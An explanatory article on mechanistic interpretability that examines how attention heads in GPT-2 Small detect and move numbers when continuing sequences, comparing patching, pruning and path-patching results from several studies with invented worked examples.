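# Attention heads that detect numbers and heads that move them in transformer arithmetic circuits

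## Attention heads and what they can do with numbers

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It carries information from one place in a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, component by component, how a network gets from its input to its output. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, few enough for researchers to examine one by one. Number sequences are useful test cases because only one continuation is right. Given "1 2 3", the model should predict "4".

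Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, traced sequence continuation in GPT-2 Small to a handful of components. They proposed that some heads mark the tokens that belong to a sequence and later components produce the next member. This proposal is rather hard to test because every head both selects tokens and adds something to the computation that depends on the tokens selected. Any claim that a head "detects" or "moves" numbers therefore depends on the details of what the head computes.

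### From tokens to logits

Language models operate on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model's task is to predict the next token from all the tokens so far. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. GPT-2 has a single token for "10", whereas Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta, splits it into "1" and "0", so Lan and colleagues used only the numbers 1 to 9 when they searched Llama-2-7B for a numeral circuit.

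The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in GPT-2 Small, and then updates that vector layer by layer. In each update, a component computes a vector and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and components influence one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

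GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block). The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Because it processes each position separately, the "2" in a prompt can influence a prediction several tokens later only if an attention head moves information about it there. Researchers number the heads by layer and by place within the layer, counting from zero, so head 9.1 is head 1 in layer 9.

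Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of these powers. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

Since the final residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them out in a form that comes to

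$$\text{logits} = \sum_{\text{heads}} h\,W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m\,W_U + x_0 W_U$$

where $h$ and $m$ are the outputs of the heads and MLPs at the last position, $x_0$ is the last token's initial vector and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. One can then ask how much a single head adds to the logit of "3" by itself. A rescaling step, layer normalisation, complicates the sum somewhat, and analysts often treat it as a fixed factor.

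### What one head computes

In the same notation, slightly simplified, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ just before the layer. The sum stops at $i$ because the model cannot draw on tokens that come later. The head multiplies each of these vectors by the matrix $W_{OV}$, scales the result by an attention weight $a_{ij}$, and adds the total to the residual stream at position $i$. The attention weights are positive and sum to 1. They come from a second formula:

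$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

This compares the query vector at the attending position with the key vector at each candidate position. The head's internal width, $d_h$, is often 64 or 128.

The QK part of the head, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head attends. The OV part, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes about the tokens it attends to, where "writing" means adding a vector to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment. If we run a model that has only attention layers, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. They are the sum of what the OV parts pass on and what the last token's initial vector contributes directly through the unembedding.

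The separation also limits what a head can express. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a one-layer model, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV part writes the same thing about "keep" whichever later word attends to it. Similarly, whatever an OV part writes about the "2" in "1 2", it also writes about the "2" in "7 2", unless an earlier component has added information about the context at that position. The QK part helps little, since each of its scores compares the attending position with only one candidate. Information about whether the "2" continues a sequence therefore has to come from earlier in the network, which is a good reason to expect detectors of some kind.

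### Circuits, ablation and patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), define a circuit as a subset of a model's components and connections that is responsible for some behaviour. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56 on their sentences. In a single sentence, a logit difference of 3.56 makes the right token about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Lan and colleagues chose the last member of the sequence as the wrong token, so for "1 2 3" they subtracted the logit of "3" from that of "4". A component whose only effect is to make the last number more likely therefore lowers the logit difference.

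Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on another prompt, and recording how far the logit difference falls. Activation patching is more selective. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Components that respond only to what the prompts share, such as the English language, produce no shift. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) patch models that compare two numbers and report such shifts on a normalised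 scale, where 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original prediction.

Replacing a component's output normally affects everything after it. Path patching limits the change to the connection between two chosen components. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that researchers can use it to tell whether a component affects the output directly or through another component.

### Detection, mover and successor heads

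We can classify the heads that handle numbers by which position they attend from, whether they write a token's type or order or a number's identity there, and whether their output affects the answer directly or only through later components.

A *detection head* attends from the number tokens, usually to other numbers. It writes information about type or order, for instance that a token is a number or that it follows its predecessor. This information does not favour "2" over "5" as an answer. When a prompt ends with a word that isn't a number, the head's output at the number tokens cannot reach the logits directly, because the model computes its prediction from the last position, so a later head has to attend to those tokens first.

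A *mover head* attends from the last position to a number and copies that number's identity to the last position. Its output can raise the number's logit directly, and a later MLP can also compute something from it. The MLP route matters in a counting task because the number in the prompt is not the answer.

A *successor head* has an OV matrix that turns a member of a sequence into the next one. When the head attends from the last position to a "2", it makes "3" more likely. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and describes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" as well as "1" into "2". Their test passes a token through the embedding, the first MLP, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, then checks which output token scores highest. The test assumes that the head attends fully to the input token, so a head can pass and still play no part in a prompt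 where it attends elsewhere.

The term "mover" predates the work on numbers. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Using path patching, they found three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, whose output at the last position strongly raised the logit difference, and called them Name Mover Heads. These heads attended mainly to the correct name, and their OV parts placed an attended name among the five highest logits in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

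The same circuit also contains two detector heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues infer that these heads write the position of the first "John". Another group of heads moves this signal to the last position, where it changes the queries of the Name Movers and turns their attention away from "John". The evidence is weaker for the detectors than for the movers. Wang and colleagues confirmed the attention pattern on random tokens, but they did not have time to check whether the QK matrix matches duplicates or whether the OV matrix copies positions.

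Detecting numbers and moving them each require both parts of a head, QK and OV. A mover whose OV part copies perfectly is useless for counting if its QK part attends to "Claire". The ability to copy is also too common to single out the head that supplies a particular number, since Elhage and colleagues examined the weights of a one-layer model and judged 10 of its 12 heads to be copying heads. A detection head's QK part may match numbers with numbers, but later components can use the match only if the OV part writes usable output.

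Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ran into the first half of this problem in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, as they describe in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their earlier analysis of a prompt ending in "Aunt" had shown the model copying "Sally" from a previous sentence, but not why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another token. When they decomposed the attention scores, they found that the heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so earlier layers had in effect labelled the token. They caution that a head's label describes its role on the prompt under study, and they expect the same head to do other things over a wider range of text. This caution applies to number heads too.

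### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses the prompt "Adam is 1. Bob is 2. Claire is", which is similar to those Lan and colleagues used. The correct continuation is "3". The prompt has ten tokens if each word, number and full stop counts as one. All weights and logits below are invented, and the model has only three heads of interest: a detector in an early layer, and a mover and a successor head in a later one.

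At the "1", the detector puts 0.6 of its attention on the "1", the only number so far, and the rest on other words. At the "2", it puts 0.5 on the "1" and 0.3 on the "2", for a total of 0.8 on numbers. Suppose its OV part turns every number into the same vector, a mark meaning "number here", and turns all other words into roughly zero. The detector then adds a mark of strength 0.6 at the "1" and 0.8 at the "2". Neither mark records which number is there. At the remaining positions, the detector attends to ordinary words and adds almost nothing.

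The mover attends from the final "is". Suppose its QK part scores each token at five times the strength of that token's mark, so the "2" scores 4.0, the "1" scores 3.0 and the other eight tokens score 0. Softmax converts these scores into attention weights of 0.66 on the "2", 0.24 on the "1" and 0.10 on the other eight tokens combined. If full attention to a number raises that number's logit by 5, the mover adds 3.3 to the logit for "2" and 1.2 to the logit for "1".

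In this example, the successor head has the same QK part, and therefore the same attention weights, but its OV part raises the logit of the next number by 10 when the head attends fully to a number. All three candidates start from a logit of 2.0, which represents the rest of the model's contribution. The head adds 6.6 to "3" and 2.4 to "2".

| Candidate | Rest of the model | Mover | Successor head | Total |
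|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 2.0 | +1.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| "2" | 2.0 | +3.3 | +2.4 | 7.7 |
| "3" | 2.0 | 0 | +6.6 | 8.6 |

The model predicts "3", with a logit 0.9 higher than that of "2". Zeroing the successor head's output puts "2" ahead by 3.3. Zeroing the mover's output *raises* the lead of "3" to 4.2, so by this measure the mover appears to hinder the prediction. In a real network that conclusion could be wrong, because a later MLP might turn the "2" that the mover supplied into a "3". Lan and colleagues attribute most of the incrementing in GPT-2 Small to an MLP.

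The detector is not in the table because it adds nothing to any logit at the last position. But if its output is set to zero, the marks vanish and both later heads give all ten tokens a score of 0, so each token gets a tenth of the attention. The mover then adds 0.5 to "1" and 0.5 to "2", and the successor head adds 1.0 to "2" and 1.0 to "3". The totals for "1", "2" and "3" are 2.5, 3.5 and 3.0, so the model now answers "2". The weights of the mover and the successor head are unchanged, so a test of their OV parts alone would show both working normally.

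## Choosing prompts that separate detecting from moving

In the invented example, the detector wrote its marks at the "1" and the "2", and the mover wrote at the final "is". Their positions differed because the prompt didn't end in a number. In a bare sequence such as "1 2 3 4", the last token is the number that the model has to increment, so no head needs to move the "4" there, and an MLP at that position could turn it into a "5". A head that marks numbers would also write its mark at the last position, where its output can reach the logits directly. If ablating a head then damages the prediction, its position doesn't show whether it was detecting numbers or moving them.

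Attention still matters in a bare sequence, since the model cannot infer from "4" alone that the numbers are increasing by one. But a head that attends from the "4" to the "3" could be checking the order or copying the "3", and the attention pattern looks the same either way.

In a sentence prompt such as "Adam is 1. Bob is 2. Claire is 3. Don is 4. Eve is", the "4" comes three tokens before the final "is". That last token is the same whatever the numbers are, so some head has to move information about the "4" to it.

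### The two prompt types compared

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network to estimate roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Lan and colleagues print readings for single prompts of both types. With "8 9 10 11", "11" was among the top three tokens after MLP 0 and MLP 1, but then dropped out until MLP 6. With a sentence prompt whose last number was "5", the top three after each of the first five MLPs were words such as "order" and "the". Numbers appeared after MLP 5, and "5" came top after MLP 6. So the last position in the sentence prompt seems to have started without a number and acquired one midway through the network.

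In *One is 1*, a hackathon report on GPT-2 Small, Mikhail L, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested both bare number sequences and sentences, because a sequence such as "1 2 3 4" does not clearly show information moving between different types of token. Some sentences used names ("Adam is 1") and others used random words instead. The results mostly resembled those for bare sequences, but heads 7.11 and 8.11 were "much darker" in the plots for the sentences. They did not think the difference was large enough to analyse in detail. When they patched the residual stream in the sentence prompts, they also saw information pass from the last digit to the last token, as one would expect if a head were moving it.

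A darker shade is weak evidence, but ablation results for head 7.11 support the same conclusion. *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model* (Lan and Barez, 2023), an earlier version of Lan and colleagues' study, used bare sequences. Removing head 7.11 from the circuit reduced performance by 24.6 percentage points on numerals, 20.4 on number words and 14.6 on months. With the sentence prompts of the published version, the losses were 41.6, 44.8 and 45.4 points. The comparison is rough because the number ranges and the circuits also differ. However, removing head 4.4 reduced performance on numerals less with sentence prompts (33.2 points) than with bare sequences (56.0 points), so the sentence circuits were not uniformly more fragile.

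This evidence does not show that head 7.11 is specific to numbers. Mikhail L and colleagues also tried a number-free prompt that repeats "A is A", and heads 7.11 and 8.11 again attended from the last token to earlier ones. They concluded that these heads may have a more general purpose, but warned that a single prompt is not a thorough test.

### The GPT-2 datasets

For their patching experiments, Mikhail L and colleagues used overlapping sequences of four numbers in digits, such as "2 3 4 5", with numbers up to 20. Their number words ran from one to ten. In the sentence prompts, they kept the same names and varied only the numbers, so differences between prompts could not come from the names.

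To compare numerals with number words and months, Lan and colleagues limited all three tasks to the values 1 to 12, because there are only twelve months. They placed the sequence members in three templates: "<name> born in", "<item> lost in" and "<item> done in", filled from 136 names and 100 items. One prompt starts with "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3.", continues to 5 with a new name each time, and ends with "Elizabeth born in", where the model should answer "6". They left out "was" because it made little difference to the predictions and took up memory. They also tried random words instead of sentences, but the model did not always continue the sequence.

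The dataset has 1,536 prompts for each task, or 4,608 in all. (According to the appendix, there are 1,024 samples from each template, which would make 3,072 per task; the stated total fits 512 from each.) Each prompt shows four members of a sequence and leaves the fifth to predict, so the range 1 to 12 allows only eight sequences, from "1 2 3 4" to "8 9 10 11". If each appears equally often, as intended, each task has 192 prompts per sequence, which differ only in their names, items and templates. The answers run from 5 to 12, so the dataset cannot show whether the same heads handle "57".

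They kept only prompts on which the model gave the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one, a logit difference of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. They also dropped any choice of names or items that didn't pass for every sequence. The filter makes sense for a study of how the model succeeds, since ablation can't reveal much about an ability the model barely has. But the resulting circuit describes GPT-2 Small on prompts it handles well, and may not explain what goes wrong on the others.

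The regular spacing of the numbers is a bigger problem for identifying detectors. Lan and colleagues avoided prompts like "1 2 house fork 3" because they wanted confident predictions, and regular spacing helps the model predict when a number comes next. In their sentences, a number comes every five tokens, and the most recent one is always four tokens before the end. A head that attends four tokens back regardless of content would therefore attend to the same token as a head that attends to the latest number.

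#### Tokenization limits

Both studies needed each sequence member to be a single token. If "eleven" is two tokens in one prompt and "five" is one token in another, the tokens after them are at different positions, so an activation saved at the last number of the first prompt doesn't line up with the last number of the second. Averaging activations over many prompts fails for the same reason. A single-token answer also means there is one logit to measure.

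GPT-2's tokenizer encodes a word differently when a space precedes it. Without the space, it splits "eleven" into two tokens and "seventeen" into three. Mikhail L and colleagues stopped at ten because of these splits, but Lan and colleagues reached twelve by putting a space before each number word. They could not have gone much further, because GPT-2 Small did not seem able to continue number words past twenty. Numerals go higher, but between 500 and 600 the model's next token is sometimes "524" and sometimes just "5", the first piece of a longer number.

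### What each corruption changes

Patching shows no effect for components that respond only to what the two prompts share, so the result depends on whether the corruption changes the tokens' type, their order, or which number is to be incremented. Mikhail L and colleagues considered several corruptions for digit sequences, including repeated members, swapped members and a non-number word, while Lan and colleagues mainly used random members of the same type. The last column of the table is inferred from the design and assumes that the numbers appear in a sentence prompt.

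| Replacement for "1 2 3 4" | Type | Order | Identity of the last number | Roles it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1 2 3 3" (repeat) | Same | Broken at the last step | Changed | Mover, successor head, order detection at the last number |
| "8 1 12 5" (random numbers) | Same | Broken | Changed | Mover, successor head, order detection |
| "1 2 3 house" (non-number word) | Changed at the end | Broken at the last step | Removed | All of these and type detection, mixed together |
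| "11 12 13 14" (another sequence) | Same | Same | Changed | Mover, successor head |

Mikhail L and colleagues chose to repeat a number, changing the final "4" to a "3", because they wanted a corruption that would push the wrong token's logit above the right one's. This changes very little of the prompt. But the model cannot draw on later tokens, so everything it computes up to the first "3" is identical in both prompts, and patching those positions has no effect. Patching therefore cannot reveal a head that marks the "2" as following the "1". At the last number, identity and order change together, because the "4" becomes a "3" and the step from the previous number goes from one to zero. A head whose activation restores the right answer might be carrying either piece of information.

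Replacing the sequence members with random ones of the same type breaks the order throughout. In Lan and colleagues' example, "1 2 3" becomes "8 1 4" and the other words stay the same. They made sure that the last two members were never consecutive. This matters because Mikhail L and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could still complete a sequence correctly when they corrupted only the earlier members. Lan and Barez sometimes saw the same when the first two of four members were out of order, though with lower logit differences. The corrupted sequence "8 1 4" also ends in the right answer to "1 2 3", so a head that merely copied the "4" would appear to help. Lan and colleagues ablated with averages over the whole corrupted dataset, which should remove most coincidences of this kind.

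Because the random members are still numbers, a head that only marks tokens as numbers should have nearly the same output on both datasets, so ablating it with the corrupted average should do little harm. Lan and colleagues describe head 1.5 as detecting similar types of token whether or not they are in order, yet removing it from the numeral circuit lowered performance by 27.8 points. Its output probably also depends on which numbers are present, their order or the surrounding words.

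The corruption has to change the token's type to expose type detection. The non-number word does this, but it changes everything else as well. A head that matters when "house" replaces the "4" could be a type detector or a mover that now has no number to move. Telling them apart requires a comparison with the results for random numbers, where a head that matters only when the replacement is a word is a better candidate for type detection. Even then, "1 2 3 house" has no obvious continuation, so it is unclear which wrong token the corrupted prompt should make more likely.

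Mikhail L and colleagues used a different sequence for ablation than for patching. They measured performance on sequences from 1 to 10 and took average activations from sequences between 11 and 20. They acknowledged that these averages lose the exact value but keep the order information, because the sequences still increase by one. The averages are therefore a poor choice for finding the whole circuit, but they could help separate roles, because ablation should leave a head that writes only type or order largely unaffected but remove the number a mover was carrying.

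Lan and colleagues also tried repeats and permutations, and report that the most important components stayed the same overall. This supports their findings about which heads matter, but it does not help identify type detectors, because repeats, permutations and random numbers all leave the type unchanged.

### Scoring the answer

Lan and colleagues use the last sequence member as the wrong token. This makes the comparison demanding, because a model that found the right number but failed to increment it would give that answer. The model also seems to reach that answer before the right one. On every bare numeral sequence they tested, the logit lens gave the last member as the top prediction at some point between MLP 6 and MLP 8, before the next member replaced it.

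The drawback of the logit difference is that both tokens are numbers. Suppose a head raises the logits of all numbers by 3 at the end of "Eve is", where the model might otherwise have predicted an ordinary word. The model may need this head to predict a number at all, but the 3 cancels in the subtraction, so the logit difference does not change. Information about type can therefore affect this measure only if later components use it to find or increment the right number.

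Suppose "5" has a logit of 15.0 and "4" has 12.5. The logit difference is 2.5, which makes "5" about 12 times as likely as "4". If ablating a head lowers the logit of "5" to 13.5, the difference falls to 1.0. The performance score is the new difference as a percentage of the old one, so it is 1.0 / 2.5 = 40%. The score would also be 40% if "5" had stayed at 15.0 and "4" had risen to 14.0. Because the score is the same whether the model lost support for the right answer or gained support for copying, the two logits are worth reporting separately.

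Mikhail L and colleagues provide real figures, though they report the logit differences without converting them. The intact model averaged 4.6237 on their digit sequences. They then ablated all the attention heads except the ten with the largest positive effects in patching, and the average fell to 3.0229:

$$\text{performance score} = \frac{3.0229}{4.6237} \times 100\% \approx 65.4\%$$

When they kept randomly chosen sets of heads instead, the average logit difference was still about 0.9, a score of roughly 19%, so the 65.4% should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero. The score also depends on where the replacement activations come from. With averages from the separate sequences between 11 and 20, keeping only head 9.1 preserved 33.1% of the intact logit difference. With averages from the test prompts themselves, it preserved 47.5%, even though they left the head intact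 only at the last position. They thought the second set of results was largely inflated by information that the ablation had failed to remove.

Scores can also fall outside 0 to 100%. When Lan and colleagues kept only the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for names, the numeral score was −6.7%, which means that the model now preferred the last member of the sequence to the right answer. When they kept only the numeral circuit and tested it on months, the score was 113.5%, so some of the ablated components must have been reducing the model's preference for the right month.

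## Selecting candidate heads

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test individually. Researchers instead use a quicker measure to rank heads or discard them one at a time, then run detailed tests on the few that remain. Every such measure misses certain kinds of head, so a head that detects numbers may be excluded before the detailed tests that could show what it does.

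### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest method takes a single run of the intact model. Because the logits are a sum of what the components write at the last position, one can compute each head's own contribution to the logit difference:

$$\text{direct effect of } h = h\,(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $h$ is the head's output at the last position, and $w_{\text{right}}$ and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the right and wrong answers. In the invented example with Adam, Bob and Claire, the right answer is "3" and the wrong answer is "2". The successor head's direct effect is 6.6 − 2.4 = 4.2, the mover's is −3.3 and the detector's is 0.

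The detector works only by changing where later heads attend, and direct logit attribution does not measure such effects. A ranking by direct effect would therefore put the detector among the heads that do nothing, although the model answered wrongly without it. Direct logit attribution can also make a mover look harmful when a later MLP depends on the number the mover supplied.

Mikhail L and colleagues applied the method to whole layers. For each type of sequence, the logit difference rose at MLPs 9 and 10 and fell at attention layers 10 and 11. The fall might come from late heads that copy numbers already in the prompt, but the layer totals are not enough to confirm this.

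### Patching one head at a time

Activation patching takes one run per head, or 144 for GPT-2 Small, plus two runs to supply the saved activations. Mikhail L and colleagues ran the model on corrupted sequences such as "1 2 3 3" and restored one component's activations at a time from the original sequence. Patching whole layers pointed to layer 9, where the MLP recovered up to about 0.6 of the logit difference and the attention layer up to about 0.2. Head 9.1 alone recovered 0.21, and no other head recovered more than 0.06. The OV part of 9.1 mattered much more than its QK part, which makes sense if the head attends to the same position in both prompts but the number there is different.

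Patching includes indirect effects, so it can find a detector that direct logit attribution misses. But if the model needs two detectors together, restoring only one may recover very little. In the reverse experiment, corrupting one head in an otherwise normal run has little effect if a second head can perform the same function. A detector whose input is the same in both prompts has no effect in either experiment.

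### Screening by attention pattern

One run is enough to record every head's attention pattern, but interpreting the patterns takes a lot of human time. Mikhail L and colleagues therefore looked mainly at heads that patching had already ranked highly. They also sketched, but did not build, an automatic screen that would label a head a "duplicate detector" if tokens attend mostly to identical tokens, and a detector of some type, such as numbers, if tokens of that type attend mostly to others of the same type. They expected the screen to produce both false positives and false negatives.

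The screen inevitably makes some mistakes because it covers only the QK part. It would select a head that attends to numbers but writes nothing useful about them. It would also miss a mover that gives a number only a fifth of its attention but has an OV part strong enough to compensate. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) selected heads by attention and by causal effect in a model that describes images, and the heads selected by causal effect did better.

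### Iterative pruning

The methods so far score each head while the rest of the model stays in place. Lan and colleagues instead removed components cumulatively, so that each test depends on what is already gone. Their procedure for GPT-2 Small works as follows:

1. Put all 144 heads and 12 MLPs in the candidate circuit.
2. Go to the last layer and ablate its MLP, using the average activation over the corrupted dataset. If the performance score falls below 80%, put the MLP back. Otherwise leave it out permanently.
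3. Test each head in that layer in the same way, one at a time, then move down a layer and repeat until the first layer is done. This is the backward sweep.
4. Test the surviving components again from the first layer to the last, taking the heads before the MLP in each layer. This is the forward sweep.
5. Alternate the two sweeps until one of them removes nothing.

Each sweep takes at most 156 tests. For Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, the researchers ran only one backward sweep and found that this was enough to identify the most important heads. They also tried ablating all the heads in a layer together and dropping the layer if performance held up. This is faster, but it can discard an important head if removing harmful heads in the same layer offsets its loss. They did not use this shortcut for their reported results.

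The 80% threshold lets removals lower the score by a total of 20 points, and the components that the procedure tests first are the most likely to be removed. The finished numeral circuit contains 14 heads and scores 81.01%, so it can lose only about one more point. At that stage, a head stays in the circuit even if removing it would lower the score by only two points. Lan and colleagues therefore call a head important only if removing it from the circuits lowers the score by at least 20 points on average. A head whose removal always lowers the score by more than 20 points stays in the circuit whatever the order of removal, but as they point out, this may not hold if the head has a backup.

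#### A four-head example

Suppose a model has two detectors in layers 2 and 4, a mover in layer 7 and a successor head in layer 9. Either detector can largely replace the other. Removing the layer 2 detector alone lowers the score by 10 points, removing the layer 4 detector alone lowers it by 5, and removing both lowers it by 63. Removing the mover lowers it by 12, and the successor head is indispensable. The table uses these invented numbers to compare a search that starts with a backward sweep to one that starts with a forward sweep. Each percentage is the score with the tested head and all previously removed heads ablated.

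| Test | Backward first | Score | Decision | Forward first | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Successor head | 35% | Keep | Layer 2 detector | 90% | Remove |
| 2 | Mover | 88% | Remove | Layer 4 detector | 37% | Keep |
| 3 | Layer 4 detector | 83% | Remove | Mover | 78% | Keep |
| 4 | Layer 2 detector | 30% | Keep | Successor head | 28% | Keep |

On the same model, the backward search ends with the layer 2 detector and the successor head, while the forward search ends with the layer 4 detector, the mover and the successor head. Further sweeps change neither result, because removing any remaining head would take the score below 80%. The backward search removed the mover because, when it tested that head, losing the mover's 12 points did not take the score below 80%.

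Pruning therefore tends to miss one of a pair of redundant detectors, as well as movers with a moderate effect. It also drops any head that lowers the logit difference, since removing it raises the score. If the corruption replaces numbers with random numbers, pruning can also miss a head that marks every number the same way.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) measured how much the order of cuts can matter. Its procedure ranks connections by estimated importance and retrains the model between cuts. With a random order, the final circuits were a median of 50 times larger, and with the ranking reversed, the procedure accepted no cuts. The retraining makes these figures a poor guide to GPT-2 Small, where the weights stay fixed.

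### Path patching for connections

A list of heads doesn't show which of them exchange information. Path patching tests the connections between components, but it takes the most compute of the methods here because a model has far more connections than components. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for GPT-2 that imply about 32,500 possible edges, which are connections from one component's output to another's input.

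Lan and colleagues first pruned components, which left fewer connections to test. They kept the discarded components ablated and worked back from the last layer. For each remaining component (the receiver), they took each earlier component (the sender) in turn and ablated only its effect on the receiver. They kept the edge between the two if the performance score fell below 80% and removed it otherwise. After testing the edges, they dropped any component with none left. The surviving edges run from heads 1.5 and 4.4 to head 7.11, and from 4.4 and 7.11 to 9.1, as one would expect if early detectors guide a later mover or successor head. But an edge does not show what information passes along it, and this method cannot recover a detector removed in the initial pruning.

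The more common version of the search starts from the logits and treats every head as a possible sender. Heads with a large effect become the receivers of the next round, so a detector enters the circuit only if the search has already found the head it influences. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of heads by accepting those whose effect exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations. This threshold is higher for early layers. If $H$ in the formula is the number of heads per layer, the threshold in GPT-2 Small rises by 0.58 standard deviations at layer 1 and 0.19 at layer 9. The adjustment is intended to exclude weak, distant effects, but it could also exclude detectors, which are often early heads with indirect effects. *APP* also leaves out MLPs, so its search would not show that a mover supplies a number to MLP 9.

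### Two lists for GPT-2 Small

The two published rankings for digits look quite different, and only head 9.1 is prominent in both. In the main table of Mikhail L and colleagues, the top heads are 9.1 (0.21), 7.10 (0.06), 10.7 and 8.8 (0.04 each). Lan and colleagues singled out 0.1, 1.5, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1.

Much of the disagreement disappears once negative effects are included. The hackathon table lists only heads that raised the logit difference when restored. An appendix ranks the heads by size regardless of sign, and 7.11 and 4.4 are both in its top ten:

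| Head | Patching effect, bare digits | In the pruned numeral circuit | In the pruned months circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | +0.21 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10 | −0.14 | No | No |
| 5.5 | −0.10 | No | No |
| 7.11 | −0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| 7.10 | +0.06 | No | Yes |
| 4.4 | −0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| 10.7 | +0.04 | No | Yes |
| 8.8 | +0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | +0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.0 | −0.03 | No | No |
| 1.5 | Not in the top ten | Yes | No |

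Five of the ten heads that patching ranked highest are in the numeral circuit, compared with about one expected by chance. So patching and pruning found largely the same region of the network, but they gave conflicting results about what some of the heads do there. Restoring head 7.11 or 4.4 during patching made the prediction worse, yet pruning kept both heads because removing them also made it worse.

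Several of the other differences probably arise because corrupting "1 2 3 4" to "1 2 3 3" introduces a repeated token. Heads 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 and 5.5 all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for names, where the model must detect that a name occurs twice. They described 0.1 as a head that attends to duplicates, and 5.5 is an induction head, which continues patterns that occurred earlier in the text. These heads may rank highly because the corrupted prompt contains a repeat, regardless of whether they help with counting. Head 0.1 could instead be in the pruned circuit because phrases such as "born in" recur throughout the sentence prompts. Lan and colleagues suspect that it responds to repetition in general.

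The corruption can also explain why head 1.5 is missing from the patching list, since patching with "1 2 3 3" doesn't reveal what a detector head writes at positions before the last number. The choice of corruption seems to matter less for pruning, because the most important heads stayed the same when Lan and colleagues varied it.

*Prompt type* is probably not the main reason the two lists disagree, since Mikhail L and colleagues got mostly similar results for bare digits and sentences. Head 7.11 may be an exception, because it stood out more in the sentences. Prompt type is still a plausible explanation in general. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 Small had to match a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost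 no overlap between the groups. Circuits also depended on the template in a task with numbers, where the model has to complete a year with a later one.

Patching and pruning could give conflicting results for heads 7.11 and 4.4 because they test a head under different conditions. Patching inserts one normal activation into a run where everything else comes from the corrupted prompt. Pruning ablates a head after most of the others, including possible backups, have been removed. For example, removing head 0.1 lowers performance on numerals by only 4.6 points in the intact model, but by 44.3 points in the pruned circuit. A head could also push the logits directly towards an earlier number while giving later heads information they need. The sign of its total effect would then depend on how much of the model still works.

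The order in which heads were removed may explain why heads 7.10 and 10.7 appear in the months circuit but not in the numeral circuit, although the prompts and corruption were of the same kind. Both heads have small positive effects in patching, and pruning can remove heads with small contributions without exceeding the allowed drop in performance. This is not conclusive, because neither study ran both methods on the same prompts with the same corruption.

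### Automated discovery and benchmarks

Researchers now automate much of the search. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from 2023, tests edges by removing them one at a time and keeps those whose removal has a large enough effect. Lan and colleagues describe their method as a simpler, coarser version of ACDC. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates these effects by multiplying the change in an activation between the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with that activation. According to Wu and colleagues, EAP can score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, because the gradient at a single point can poorly predict the effect of a large change.

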